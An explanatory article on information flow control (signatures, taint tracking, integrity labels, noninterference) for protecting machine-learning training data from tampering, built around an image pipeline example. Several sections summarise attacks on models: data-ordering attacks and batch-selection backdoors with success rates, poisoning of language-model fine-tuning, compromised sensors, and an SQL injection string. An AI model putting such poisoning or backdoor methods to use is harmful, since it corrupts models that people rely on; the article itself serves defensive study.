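# Information flow control against data tampering in machine-learning systems

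## What signatures, taint tracking and integrity labels do

Information flow control is a set of computer security methods for governing which data may influence which results. A system labels each piece of data, carries the label through every copy and computation, and applies rules to the labels at chosen points. Much of the theory dates from the 1970s, when the main worry was secrets leaking out of shared computers. The same theory, applied in reverse, keeps unreliable data out of important computations. It is used this way in machine learning, where a model processes whatever input it receives, often long after anyone last checked the data.

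### A photo on its way to a model

In a small image pipeline, a camera signs each photo, and a server receives the file and verifies the signature. The server then decodes the compressed file into a grid of colour values, shrinks the grid to 224 by 224 pixels and joins the picture with a class label from another file, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Finally, it groups the items into batches and copies each batch to a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs the model. A class label is the answer that a model should learn for a picture, whereas the integrity labels described below record how far to trust a piece of data.

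After the signature check, anyone with access to the server, its storage or its software has several openings.

| Step after the check | What someone could alter |
|---|---|
| Open the file | Replace the file on disk before the decoder reads it |
| Decode | Install a decoder that changes some pixels, or edit decoded pictures that the server stores for reuse |
| Shrink | Change the resizing code or its settings file |
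| Join with a class label | Edit the class-label file, which the camera never signed, or shift it by one line so that each photo takes its neighbour's answer |
| Batch | Drop, repeat or swap items |
| Copy to the GPU | Overwrite the batch in memory before the model reads it |

Programmers call the opening in the top row a time-of-check, time-of-use error, and it is easy to make. *LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) describes a Linux security module whose early versions had many such errors. The module copied a file name, checked its copy and approved the request. Linux then fetched the name again from memory that the requesting program could change in between. Fraser fixed this by making one copy and using it for both the check and the file operation. The photo server should likewise read the file into memory once, then verify and decode that same copy.

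### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of some bytes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and changing a single bit of the file in practice gives a completely different result. To create a digital signature, the camera computes the hash of the photo file and applies its private key, a secret number that stays inside the camera. The signature travels with the file. The server computes the hash again from the bytes it received and uses the matching public key to test whether the signature fits. *Digital Signatures*, a page from NIST, the US standards institute, lists two assurances that a valid signature gives the recipient, that the claimed signer did sign and that nobody has modified the information since.

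Both assurances concern one exact string of bytes. Suppose the photo measures 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. The decoder turns a file of a few megabytes into 36 million colour values, and the resizer reduces those to 150,528 (224 × 224 pixels with three colours each). Each stage changes the bytes and therefore the hash, so the camera's signature no longer verifies. A malicious edit causes the same failure, so a failed check cannot distinguish tampering from routine processing, even when people would call the resized photo "unmodified". The server cannot get a new camera signature for the resized photo, because the private key is in the camera.

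A newer signature scheme would not help. FIPS 204 and FIPS 205, two US standards from August 2024 designed to resist quantum computers, do the same job as their predecessors, which is to detect unauthorized modifications and authenticate the signer (Federal Register, 2024). The server could sign the small picture with its own key. Anyone could then check that the signature on those 150,528 values came from the server's key, but not that the server made the values from the camera's photo.

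### Taint tracking

Connecting the small picture with the verified file requires something that travels with the data through decoding and resizing. Taint tracking marks data where it enters a program and, as the program runs, passes the mark to whatever is computed from that data. Data first receives a mark at a source, and the program checks the mark at a sink. *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis* (Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley) divides a tracker's rules into introduction, propagation and checking, and illustrates them with a three-line program. The program receives the number 20 as input.

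| Line | Statement | Values afterwards | Tags afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `x := 2 * get_input()` | x = 40 | x tainted |
| 2 | `y := 5 + x` | x = 40, y = 45 | x tainted, y tainted |
| 3 | `goto y` | the program halts | x tainted, y tainted |

On line 1, the input arrives with a taint tag. The constant 2 has none, but under the propagation rule a result is tainted if either operand is, so x is tainted. On line 2, the tag spreads to y in the same way. Line 3 would make the program jump to instruction 45, an address that an outsider chose, and attackers take over programs this way. The tracker checks the tag on y and stops the program.

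In the photo pipeline, the class-label file and the signature check are sources, and the main sink is the model's input. Decoding, resizing and batching happen between the sources and the sink, and each needs a propagation rule.

Over-tainting marks data that the source did not influence, so the server discards good batches. Under-tainting fails to mark data that the source did influence, so a tampered photo can reach the model. Which error a lost tag causes depends on the default. Schwartz and colleagues describe the usual convention, in which everything starts out untainted and only suspicious inputs are tagged. Under this convention, called negative labelling, suspicious pictures are treated as clean if the server writes them to disk without their tags. Positive labelling marks trusted data and rejects anything unmarked, so losing a tag causes the server to reject a good picture, not accept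 a bad one. It is the natural choice for a pipeline that starts from a signature check. However, it does not help against changes the tracker misses, such as a library function overwriting pixels in place while leaving the trusted mark intact.

A tag can hold more than one bit. Schwartz and colleagues note that a tracker can also store which source the taint came from. Engineers call a record of every earlier item that contributed to a result its lineage.

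### Influence without copying

Everything in the three-line program happens by explicit flow: the program copies a value or computes with it. Data can also exert influence by deciding what the program does next, which is an implicit flow. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, give a very short example, where x is either 0 or 1:

`y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0`

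A program sets y to 1, then changes it to 0 if x is 0. If x can only be 0 or 1, y ends up equal to x, even though the program only assigned constants to y. A tracker that follows only copying and arithmetic doesn't mark y as tainted, even when x came from an attacker. The photo pipeline has the same kind of flow, called an implicit flow, if the server reads an unsigned list of photo numbers and leaves those photos out. No value from the list enters any pixel, but whoever writes the list controls which photos reach the model.

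One remedy is to label the program's current position as well as its data. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) describes Fenton's Data Mark Machine, which does this. When the machine enters a branch, it adds the condition's label to its position's label, and anything it writes inside the branch has to satisfy both. It restores the old label when it leaves the branch. Fenton proved that this is sufficient when each variable has a fixed label. If labels change as the program runs, the method still fails on the example above, because when x is 1 the program skips the branch, writes nothing, and y keeps its clean label.

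Denning and Denning instead have the compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, examine both branches before anything runs. This check is imprecise. No procedure can decide in general whether a forbidden flow will ever happen, so their compiler rejects any program whose text contains one. For example, it rejects `if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z` when z may not flow into y, although the two conditions can never both hold.

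### Labels as an ordering

An engineer may want finer distinctions than trusted and untrusted, for instance between photos from verified cameras, unsigned photos from staff and photos from the open web. Denning's 1976 paper gives the general theory. It defines a finite set of classes, which are the possible labels, and a flow relation, written A → B when data of class A may move into a place of class B. An operator, ⊕, combines classes. If a has class A and b has class B, the result of any function of a and b has class A ⊕ B.

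Denning derived the rest from what it means for information to flow. Data may always stay in its own class. If A → B and B → C, then A → C must also hold, since otherwise a program could get around the ban by moving data through B. If no two classes are interchangeable, the classes form an ordering, and A ⊕ B is the lowest class into which both A and B may flow. Mathematicians call an ordering with such combined classes a lattice. A sequence of steps is therefore safe whenever each step is safe, so the photo server can check decoding, resizing and batching one at a time.

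Denning wrote about secrecy, where public data may flow into a secret file but not the reverse. For integrity the order turns over. Trusted data may flow anywhere, and untrusted data only into places labelled untrusted. With higher numbers standing for more trust, the propagation rule becomes:

label of result = min(labels of all inputs)

A result is only as trusted as its least trusted input. A verified photo stays trusted through the decoder. It also stays trusted through the resizer if the output size, 224, is a constant in trusted code, because Denning allows ordinary constants into the class that may flow anywhere. If the resizer reads the size from a settings file, the file's integrity label also limits how trusted the result can be. When the server joins the picture with a class label from an unsigned file, the pair becomes untrusted. If that pair goes into a batch of 64 with a single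 integrity label, the whole batch becomes untrusted, including the other 63 items, which may have been good.

An integrity label can be the set of outsiders who may have influenced the data, for example {web scraper} for a picture and {labelling contractor} for its class label. Neither of these is more trusted than the other, so such labels don't form a single ranking. Combining the two gives {web scraper, labelling contractor}, which is less trusted than either. The "least trusted input" then means the most trusted label that is at or below every input's label.

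The theory allows a place that receives data to have either a fixed label or one that changes with its contents. If the label is fixed, the system must refuse data whose integrity is too low for it. Otherwise, the system accepts the data and lowers the label.

### Biba's rules and the low-water mark

Both options appear in the integrity policies that Ken Biba published in the 1970s. According to Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, only the strict one had much continuing influence, and it is what people usually mean by "the Biba model". Biba gave an integrity level to running programs as well as to files. Under strict integrity:

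- a program may read only data at its own level or above;
- a program may write only to data at its own level or below;
- a program may call on another program only at its own level or below.

No chain of reads and writes can then carry data from a low integrity level to a high one. But a high-integrity photo server is also not allowed to open the unsigned class-label file, or even to read an incoming photo to check its signature.

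The low-water-mark policy lets a program read lower-integrity data, but then sets the program's level to the minimum of its old level and the level of what it read. Fraser's LOMAC brought this policy to ordinary Linux machines with two levels, high for system files and low for user files and everything from the network. As soon as a high-level program reads from the network, LOMAC demotes it, and from then on it cannot modify high-level files. LOMAC never promotes a program again. It also cannot distinguish a program that read bad data without being compromised from one that an attacker now controls, so it treats them alike. *Integrity Policies* (2008), a set of lecture slides from Portland State University, describes the policy's drawback as "Everything gets contaminated". For example, a photo server under this policy would become untrusted after its first download, and so would every picture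 it wrote afterwards.

Biba also had less strict variants. A ring policy lets programs read anything and restricts only what they write. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, this relies on programs processing their inputs correctly, whereas the low-water-mark policies allow for the possibility that a program is contaminated by what it reads. An audit policy blocks nothing and records the lowest level that could have contributed to each item. *Integrity Protection Models*, a set of course slides, likens this to tainting, and a label tracker in the photo pipeline is indeed close to Biba's audit policy with a check added at the model's input. The tracker can also label each picture separately, whereas Biba's rules lower the level of the whole program, although finer tracking usually adds more overhead.

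### Letting untrusted data in

If labels can only fall, no useful system stays trusted for long, so Fraser had to make exceptions. LOMAC keeps a short list of trusted programs that it never demotes, including the ones that write the system log and handle secure remote logins. It also has a tool that lets an administrator copy a downloaded file into the high-level area, presumably after inspecting it. Fraser acknowledged that if an attacker takes over one of the trusted programs while it runs at the high level, LOMAC does not stop the damage.

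David Clark and David Wilson had made such exceptions the centre of their model in 1987. They divided data into constrained items, which the system keeps valid, and unconstrained items, such as anything a user types in. Only certified programs, called transformation procedures, may change constrained items. A procedure that accepts unconstrained input must either turn each possible value into a valid constrained item or reject it. Later writers use the term endorsement for cases like this, where trusted code deliberately raises an integrity label. The signature check in the photo pipeline is an endorsement, because the file arrives untrusted and receives a trusted label only if it passes.

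*Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications* (Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer) presents the models side by side. Each model sets a condition on every flow into a trusted program.

| Model | Condition on each flow into the program |
|---|---|
| Biba, strict integrity | The sender's integrity is at least as high as the receiver's |
| Clark–Wilson | The receiving input has a filter that upgrades or discards low-integrity data |
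| CW-Lite | The sender's integrity is high enough, or the receiving input has a filter |

Clark and Wilson also required assurance that the certified programs are correct. Shankar and colleagues say most widely used systems had no information-flow check because such formal verification was too burdensome. Their CW-Lite drops that requirement and requires filters only where untrusted data can arrive. Developers write a filter for each such input and mark it with a one-line annotation. An administrator decides which programs to trust and runs a tool called Gokyo, which reads the machine's access-control policy and lists the unfiltered flows from untrusted programs into the trusted one. The method found several errors in the default policies for OpenSSH, a remote-login program, and vsftpd, a file-transfer server. In the paper's example of such an error, an untrusted user cannot edit the login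 program's settings file directly but can affect it through a scheduled script. The resizer's settings file in the photo pipeline could have the same weakness.

CW-Lite gives assurance that no filter was left out, but not that the filters work. For the photo server, a check of this kind could establish that every incoming file passes through the signature verifier. Finding out whether the verifier accepts forged signatures would still require testing, review or proof.

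Shankar and colleagues use the term trusted computing base for the programs that an administrator must trust to trust the application. For a certificate about a model's input, the term has to cover all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the certificate to be reliable. In the photo pipeline, that includes the camera's key storage, the verifier, the decoder, the resizer, the operating system, the GPU's driver and the label tracker. Attestation, a signed statement by hardware or a trusted service about which software ran, can confirm that the server loaded the expected decoder. It cannot show that the decoder is free of bugs, and an attacker who takes over the decoder may be able to rewrite the labels in memory along with the pixels.

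## Stating exactly what is to be certified, and against whom

A certificate for the photo pipeline might read "the data has not been modified since signing". That sentence could express several claims, and a pipeline can satisfy one while failing another. An auditor needs to know which claim is meant and who could try to make it false.

### Four claims about the model's input

Let S be the signed items that passed verification. Let the trusted inputs T be S plus the settings and constants that only trusted people can write, and let U be all the data that anyone else can write. The pipeline is a program P, and the model receives x = P(T, U).

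| Claim | Name | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Byte identity | x = s for some item s in S |
| (b) | Approved derivation | x = f(s₁, …, sₖ), where f consists only of approved functions and every sᵢ is in S |
| (c) | Integrity noninterference | P(T, U) = P(T, U′) for every T and every pair U, U′ |
| (d) | Explicit-flow noninterference | (c) holds for the copying and arithmetic in each run, leaving out the decisions |

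Byte identity is the easiest to check because the auditor only has to compare two hashes. Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*, call this kind of property value invariance. An expression must have the same value at the end of the program as at the start, although the program may change it in between. The photo pipeline fails this test as soon as it decodes a file. It could pass if someone signed the finished small picture and the server delivered it to the GPU unchanged.

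Approved derivation allows data to be processed, but only by approved functions. Birgisson and colleagues write such properties as one expression evaluated at the start, another evaluated at the end, and a relation that must hold between them. For a photo, the relation is that the picture at the model's input equals the signed file after it is decoded and shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. The auditor can test this by repeating the decoding and shrinking. But the claim doesn't restrict who chooses the function. If cropping to the left half and cropping to the right half are both approved, an attacker who picks the half for each photo can cut the stop signs out of the training data without violating the claim.

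Noninterference rules this out. If two runs have the same trusted inputs, the model must receive the same data in both, whatever the untrusted inputs were. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of an aircraft, where data entered into the entertainment system must not affect the autopilot, although the autopilot may send the arrival time to the screens. An auditor can't establish noninterference from a log of one run, because it is defined by comparing runs. The auditor has to work out what the pipeline would have done with other untrusted data.

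The definition also compares only runs that finish, so it leaves out any influence an attacker gains by stopping the program. Birgisson and colleagues consider this influence negligible in their setting, but it may not be for a photo server that restarts after a crash and skips the file it was reading. Anyone who can crash that server's decoder can remove photos. To cover this case, P has to include the restart.

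Random shuffling requires another adjustment to the definition, because two honest runs will differ even on the same data. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) compares the probabilities of outputs instead. In its secrecy version, if two datasets contain the same items that a group of users may read, every set of outputs must be equally likely with either dataset. For integrity, the same condition applies to two datasets that contain the same trusted items.

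### Counting explicit flows only

Many taint trackers ignore implicit flows because following every decision in a program is difficult. In *Explicit Secrecy*, Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues worked out what such a tracker can guarantee. They start from a definition by Volpano, which reduces a run to the assignments and outputs executed, leaving out the tests that chose between branches. The resulting straight-line program must satisfy noninterference. The definition concerns secrets but can be reversed for integrity.

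This claim is weaker than full noninterference in that it ignores implicit flows. However, Schoepe and colleagues show that neither claim implies the other. Suppose the resizer reads a size from an unsigned settings file:

`if size = 224 then n := size else n := 224`

Here n is always 224, so noninterference holds, but the explicit-flow claim fails because one branch copies an untrusted value into n. A tracker would over-taint by marking every photo resized in that branch as untrusted. *We are Family* (Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld) describes a range of checks between noninterference and the explicit-flow claim, which trade missed flows against wrongly rejected programs.

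The table tests three of the claims on the photo pipeline. Byte identity fails in every row, because the server decodes the photos.

| What happens | Approved derivation | Noninterference | Explicit flows only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted code decodes and shrinks verified photos | holds | holds | holds |
| An intruder edits the stored decoded pictures | fails | fails | fails |
| The server adds class labels from an unsigned file | fails | fails | fails |
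| An unsigned list names photos to leave out | holds | fails | holds |
| The resizer accepts an unsigned size only if it is 224, as above | holds | holds | fails |
| A bug in the trusted decoder turns every photo black | fails | holds | holds |

The last row assumes the auditor approved decoding as the image format defines it. If the auditor instead approved a particular decoder program, including its bugs, approved derivation also holds in that row.

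### Contamination and suppression

The black photos would ruin the training, although nothing untrusted reached the model. In *Quantification of Integrity*, Clarkson and Schneider distinguish contamination, where untrusted information reaches a trusted output, from suppression, where correct information is lost from the output. They illustrate the difference with three one-line programs that should each copy a trusted input t to an output o. Here u is the untrusted input, n is random noise, and xor flips each bit of t where the other value has a 1.

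| Program | Contamination | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| `o := (t, u)` | yes | no |
| `o := t xor n` | no | yes |
| `o := t xor u` | yes | yes |

A user of the first program could simply ignore u. Clarkson and Schneider still count its presence as damage, as taint tracking does.

Clarkson and Schneider measure contamination in bits, as the amount that someone who sees the trusted inputs and outputs can learn about the untrusted inputs. Under noninterference this amount is zero. If an unsigned setting picks one of four equally likely crops for the whole training run, contamination is at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. They suggest that some systems could accept a limited amount, for instance from an untrusted sensor that cannot change the result much. For training data, a low number of bits is poor evidence that the harm is small, because a single bit is enough to choose between the right class-label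 file and one shifted by a line.

Suppression needs a standard of comparison because every resizer discards information. The resizer in the photo pipeline keeps less than half a percent of the colour values. Clarkson and Schneider define program suppression by comparing the output with the correct output, not with the input, so a correct resizer loses nothing by this measure. The faulty decoder loses the whole picture.

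All four claims miss some suppression:

- Byte identity and approved derivation can exclude damage inside a picture, but neither excludes a missing picture.
- Noninterference excludes losses that an attacker causes through untrusted inputs, but not losses from bugs or random noise.
- The explicit-flow claim misses those too, and also misses an attacker who gets photos skipped through an unsigned list.

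Clarkson and Schneider found no meaningful counterpart to suppression in the theory of secrecy. A secrecy tool turned into an integrity tool by reversing the labels will therefore not check for lost data.

### Claims about the whole collection

If each photo has its own signature, 10,000 valid signatures don't show that there should have been 10,001 photos. A claim about the collection needs a trusted statement of what the collection is, such as a signed manifest that lists the hash of every photo together with its class label. Four things can then go wrong even if every item is genuine:

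- omission, where an item on the manifest never reaches the model;
- duplication, where an item arrives more often than planned;
- replay, where an old item with a valid signature arrives in place of a current one;
- reordering, where someone untrusted chooses the sequence.

Checking the count of delivered items against the manifest reveals missing and duplicated items. Detecting replay also requires the signed bytes to include something that identifies the occasion, such as a date or run number.

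Noninterference rules out all four kinds of interference after verification if x means everything the model receives, in sequence, and the manifest is a trusted input. If x means a single picture, noninterference still permits the unsigned list of photos to leave out, because the remaining photos are unchanged. Neither definition protects against someone on the network withholding a photo before it reaches the server. Withholding a photo changes S, so the expected count has to come from the camera's side.

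### Attacks that change only the order

Reordering may sound harmless, but most training methods depend on random order. In stochastic gradient descent, the training program measures the model's error on one batch, computes the gradient (how the error changes with each of the model's weights) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It then moves to the next batch. A full pass through the data is an epoch. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, write the weights after one epoch as

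θ_end = θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + η² Σⱼ Σₖ﹤ⱼ ∇∇Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇Lₖ(θ₁) + higher-order terms

where θ₁ is the starting weights, η the step size and Lⱼ the error on batch j. The first sum is the same in any order. The double sum combines each batch with the batches before it, so whoever controls the order can influence it.

Their attacker sits between the stored data and the model, for example in the operating system, the disk, the storage manager or the code that picks batches. The attacker doesn't need access to the model. During the first epoch, the attack code passes the data along unchanged, records it and trains a small substitute model on it. After that, it ranks the data by the substitute's error and delivers it in a harmful order, such as lowest error first. The table gives test accuracy under the most damaging order for each dataset, with batches of 32.

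| Dataset | Normal training | Whole batches reordered | Individual items rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 90.5% | 78.2% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | 75.6% | 51.5% | 18.0% |
| AG News (news topics) | 90.9% | 90.4% | 56.5% |

The last column understates the damage because Shumailov and colleagues report each model's best epoch, which for these attacks was the first, before any reordering began. In almost all later epochs, the image models were close to random guessing. Reordering whole batches barely affected the news model, however, so the harm depends on the task. In another experiment, the attacker reordered batches only in epoch 10, and accuracy was still about 3% lower at epoch 100.

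Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors, which make a model give a chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern appears in a picture. The attacker computes the gradient that a batch of doctored pictures would produce, draws 300 random batches of genuine pictures and delivers the one whose gradient is closest. With a flag-like trigger and full access to the model, the attack succeeded on 91% of test pictures, with a standard deviation of 13 points across target classes. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 78.5%, compared with 79.6% after normal training, so a routine accuracy test would probably miss the backdoor. Without access to the model, the attack succeeded on 49% to 68% of test pictures, depending on the batch size. With a trigger made of nine white lines, it succeeded on 34% or less. Attacks with doctored pictures succeeded on over 99%, and normal training gave about 10%, which is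 chance.

The backdoor that Shumailov and colleagues describe as a matter of data order involves more than reordering, because the attacker chooses what goes into each batch. Some pictures can repeat and others may never appear. Counting items against the manifest could reveal this, but not the attacks in the table, which can use every item exactly once per epoch.

Later results vary widely. In *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), an attacker with full access to a small handwritten-digit classifier moved 100 of the 60,000 training examples to the front, each chosen to push down the weights in one layer. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% for normal training. Each figure comes from a single run, and moving 20 examples did more damage than moving 50, so some of the difference may be chance. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) reports a far larger effect.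 On one task, two fixed orders led to 99.5% test accuracy, while random order gave 0.30% with the same data and computation. Another order prevented learning entirely. The paper concludes that existing data audits cannot detect such effects, because every example is legitimate and the overall mix is unchanged.

An audit can at least record the order in which training used the data. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, proposes a signed hash tree, in which one top hash covers many entries, including the number of every item used at each training step. A verifier can then repeat all or part of the training. Spot checks can miss a small fraud. If 5 of 2,500 segments are false and the verifier repeats 50 at random, they will miss all 5 about 90% of the time. Even a full check would confirm only that the trainer used the recorded order, which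 someone may have chosen to cause harm.

The claim should therefore also say where the data order came from. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers show where the randomness in their batches came from. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud have the trainer commit to a random seed in advance. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) derives the order from the top hash of the committed data. Random selection is still not enough if the data contains near-duplicates. *zkUnlearner* (2025) deals with proving that a trainer has removed an item, and there a neighbour with the same gradient can stand in for the removed item however the batches are drawn.

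"Shuffled" also needs a definition. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) reports that a search of public GitHub code found about 10,800 files that shuffle the data before batching it, and 290 that batch it first and then shuffle the batches. The second method changes the order of the batches but keeps the same items together.

### Data that was bad before signing

Each of the four claims takes S as given. Noninterference, for example, compares runs with the same trusted inputs. If an attacker gets a bad photo signed, S is different, and the pipeline can process the photo without violating the claim. The same happens if someone holds a printed stop sign in front of the camera, or if an annotator mistakenly signs the class label "cat" for a dog. An attacker can also use an image-scaling attack, crafting a photo that turns into a different picture when an approved resizer shrinks it.

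A small amount of bad data can lower a model's accuracy. Li and colleagues added 200 artificial digits, all with the same class label, to the 60,000 real ones. In nine of ten tests with one version of the attack, accuracy after five epochs was about 86% to 88%, compared with about 96% normally, even though the trainer shuffled everything. An honest shuffle may even help the attacker. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that in experiments on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model, attacks worked best when the poisoned samples were spread evenly through the data rather than concentrated at the beginning or the end.

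The recording device itself can be compromised. Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, put malware inside a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and showed that it could add false objects and remove real ones before the data left the sensor. In one test, a vehicle hit an obstacle that the malware had hidden. If such a sensor signed its output, the signatures on the altered data would be valid. Hallyburton and Pajic also note that an attacker who inserts code into the sensor's software before the manufacturer signs it, or who steals the signing key, gets a valid signature on malicious code. Similarly, an attacker with a stolen camera key could sign any picture, and the pipeline would treat it as a member of S.

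Berghoff says that verifying the training procedure doesn't show that the data was free of manipulation, and recommends separate methods for detecting poisoned data. A certificate should state the same limit. A pipeline can support the claim "The model received only pictures derived from files signed with these camera keys", but not the claim "The training data is trustworthy".

### A form for the threat model

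The first part of the form lists who can write to each place that affects the model's input. File permissions alone aren't enough to compile this list. Shankar and colleagues point out that attackers can also use shared memory and pipes, which are channels between running programs. For the photo pipeline, the list might begin like this.

| Place | Intended writer | Others who may be able to write there |
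|---|---|---|
| Incoming photo folder | Cameras | Anyone who can reach the server over the network |
| Stored decoded pictures | Decoder | Storage administrators, other programs on the same account |
| Class-label file | Head of labelling | Contractors, the script that merges their work |
| Resizer settings | Release engineer | Anyone who can edit a script that rewrites the file |
| Random seed and batch order | Sampling code | Storage manager, code that loads data ahead of time |
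| Batch in GPU memory | Data loader | GPU driver, other programs on the same GPU |

For each entry in the last column, the auditor can either treat the place as untrusted, so that its contents belong to U, or add the person or program to the trusted computing base and say why. Shumailov and colleagues note that different parties may control the storage and loading components for a large model, so the list can extend beyond one company.

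The second part records the claim itself.

| Entry | Example for the photo pipeline |
|---|---|
| Sink | The batch in GPU memory, immediately before the model reads it |
| Claim | Noninterference, including implicit flows |
| Scope | Every batch in one training run, in sequence |
| Expected collection | The signed manifest, with each item used once per epoch |
| Order | A shuffle of individual items, from a seed fixed before training |
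| Signers | Cameras sign photo files; the head of labelling signs the manifest |
| Trusted computing base | Camera key storage, verifier, decoder, resizer, sampling code, data loader, operating system, GPU driver, label tracker |
| Approved functions | Decoding to a named standard; shrinking to 224 by 224 with a named method |
| Outside the claim | Staged or poisoned photos, wrong class labels, stolen keys, photos withheld before they reach the server |

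## Attaching, carrying and checking the label

Once the threat model specifies a sink and a claim, an engineer can write the tracker. For the photo pipeline, three short functions track data from the signed file to the model. Each item they handle is a value paired with its integrity label.

```
load(file, signature, key):
    bytes = private_copy(file)
    if not verify(bytes, signature, key): fail(file)
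    return endorse(bytes, TRUSTED)

apply(f, inputs):
    value = f(values of inputs)
    label = min(label of f, labels of inputs)
    return read_only(value, label)

deliver(batch):
    for item in batch:
        if item.label < TRUSTED: fail(item)
    log(batch)
    model.read(batch)
```

Only `load` raises a label. It verifies and endorses the same private copy, so nobody can swap the file between the two steps. `apply` runs every later step, such as decoding, resizing and joining, and gives the result the lowest label among the inputs. The function f also has a label, which depends on whether someone has approved it, so an unapproved decoder produces an untrusted picture even from a verified file. `deliver` checks the label at the sink, and if the check fails, `fail` writes a log entry and withholds the item.

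After approved functions process a verified photo, `deliver` accepts the photo if its class label comes from the signed manifest and refuses it if the label comes from an unsigned file.

`apply` also covers decisions made inside a step, because the result takes the labels of all the inputs no matter how f uses them. If an unsigned list names photos to leave out, the engineer passes the list to the selection step as an input, and everything that step returns becomes untrusted. This works only if f reads nothing except the inputs passed to it. If a resizer opens its own settings file, `apply` doesn't add that file's label to the result.

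The check should run as late as possible, because it can't detect tampering that happens afterwards. If the batch is still in ordinary memory when `deliver` runs, anyone relying on the certificate also has to trust the code that copies the batch to the GPU.

### Positive or negative labelling

In *WASP* (2008), Halfond, Orso and Manolios argued for positive labelling with a tool that stops SQL injection. In this attack, someone types text into a web form and the database runs part of it as a command. The login name `admin' --`, for example, can turn the rest of a login query into a comment, which removes the PIN check. WASP marks as trusted any string that developers wrote into the program, and carries the mark with each character. Just before a query goes to the database, WASP splits it into keywords, operators and values, and blocks it if any keyword or operator contains an unmarked character.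 Users can still supply values, such as their names. In the example, the quotation mark and the dashes came from the user, so WASP blocks the query.

The argument depends on what happens when developers forget a source. At first, they marked only form input as untrusted, and attackers moved on to cookies, uploaded files, server variables and the database. Under negative labelling, a forgotten source lets attacks through, possibly unnoticed, whereas under positive labelling it blocks legitimate queries, which developers are likely to notice in testing.

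In tests on ten web applications, WASP stopped all 12,826 attacks that would otherwise have worked and allowed all 13,166 legitimate requests. The tests did not include multi-stage attacks, such as planting text in the database for a later query to use. None of the ten applications needed trusted sources beyond the strings in its own code. The photo pipeline also has only a few trusted sources, namely the verified files, the signed manifest and the constants in trusted code.

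Lost labels have the same lopsided effect. Suppose a photo passes through 20 steps, and each step independently drops the label 1% of the time. The label survives with probability 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818, so about 18% of labelled photos arrive without their label. With positive labelling, the server would reject about 1,820 of 10,000 good photos, and an engineer would soon notice. With negative labelling, about 18 of every 100 tampered photos would reach the model without their warning label and look like any other photo.

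In practice, label losses tend to cluster. If a library drops every label on one file format, positive labelling rejects every photo from cameras that use that format, and the model trains without them. A false rejection is therefore safe only in that it lets nothing untrusted in. Anyone who can trigger the loss can keep chosen photos out of the training data.

An engineer who converts a tracker from negative to positive labelling has to change how it combines labels as well as what the mark means. LLVM's *DataFlowSanitizer Design Document* describes a tracker, built into a widely used compiler, that combines labels with OR. OR is correct if 1 means untrusted, because one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. But if 1 means trusted, adding an untrusted number to a trusted pixel gives 1 OR 0 = 1, and the tracker treats the sum as trusted. Positive labelling needs AND, and constants then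 have to be marked as trusted too, or doubling a trusted pixel would make it untrusted.

The engineer could instead keep OR, mark all data as untrusted at the start, and remove the mark only after a signature check. But according to LLVM's *DataFlowSanitizer* manual, newly allocated memory gets the label 0 by default. That label would now mean trusted, so the engineer would have to change that default too.

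*Trident* (2026), a design for securing AI agents, uses positive labelling, which means that a stored value is trusted only if its source is trusted and nothing untrusted contributed to it, apart from information that the planning model has already seen. Free text starts out untrusted. For example, when an agent pays a caterer's invoice, the account number on the invoice is untrusted, and only the number in the trusted vendor record can go into the recipient field.

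### Stale labels

Positive labelling fails safely when a mistake removes a label. Other mistakes change the data but leave its label in place. The table shows what happens when code that the tracker can't monitor moves bytes.

| Untracked event | Positive labelling | Negative labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Copies trusted bytes to unlabelled memory | good photo rejected | good photo accepted |
| Copies untrusted bytes to unlabelled memory | bad photo rejected | bad photo accepted |
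| Writes untrusted bytes over trusted ones | bad photo accepted | bad photo accepted |

In the bottom row, the label is stale, and positive labelling has no advantage. This could happen if a sharpening library written in C receives the memory address of a picture and changes the pixels in place, using an unsigned settings file. The Python code that holds the label would not detect the change. WASP similarly doesn't track native methods, which are compiled routines that a Java program can call, and Halfond and colleagues acknowledge that the marks on a string may be wrong after such a call.

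Developers using LLVM's tool list the precompiled functions that it can't track and specify how each one treats labels. The "discard" category is for functions that either update the labels of any memory they write to or don't write to memory the program can see. If a developer puts a decoder there by mistake, the decoder writes new pixels but leaves the old labels in place. The "custom" category is safer for a decoder because the tool then calls a wrapper in which the developer sets the labels.

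When a program reuses memory, an otherwise harmless copy can also leave new data with a stale label. After the server has finished with a trusted photo, it may put an untrusted one in the same memory. By default, LLVM's tool clears labels whenever a program allocates or frees memory. A data loader that refills one buffer for every batch does neither, so labels from one batch can remain on the next.

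#### Read-only buffers

`apply` returns a read-only result, so each step has to write to a new buffer. The operating system can make whole pages of memory read-only, typically 4,096 bytes each, and stop any program that tries to write to them. A small picture with one byte per colour value takes up 37 pages. A read-only flag on a Python array is weaker, because another array may share the same memory and still allow writes.

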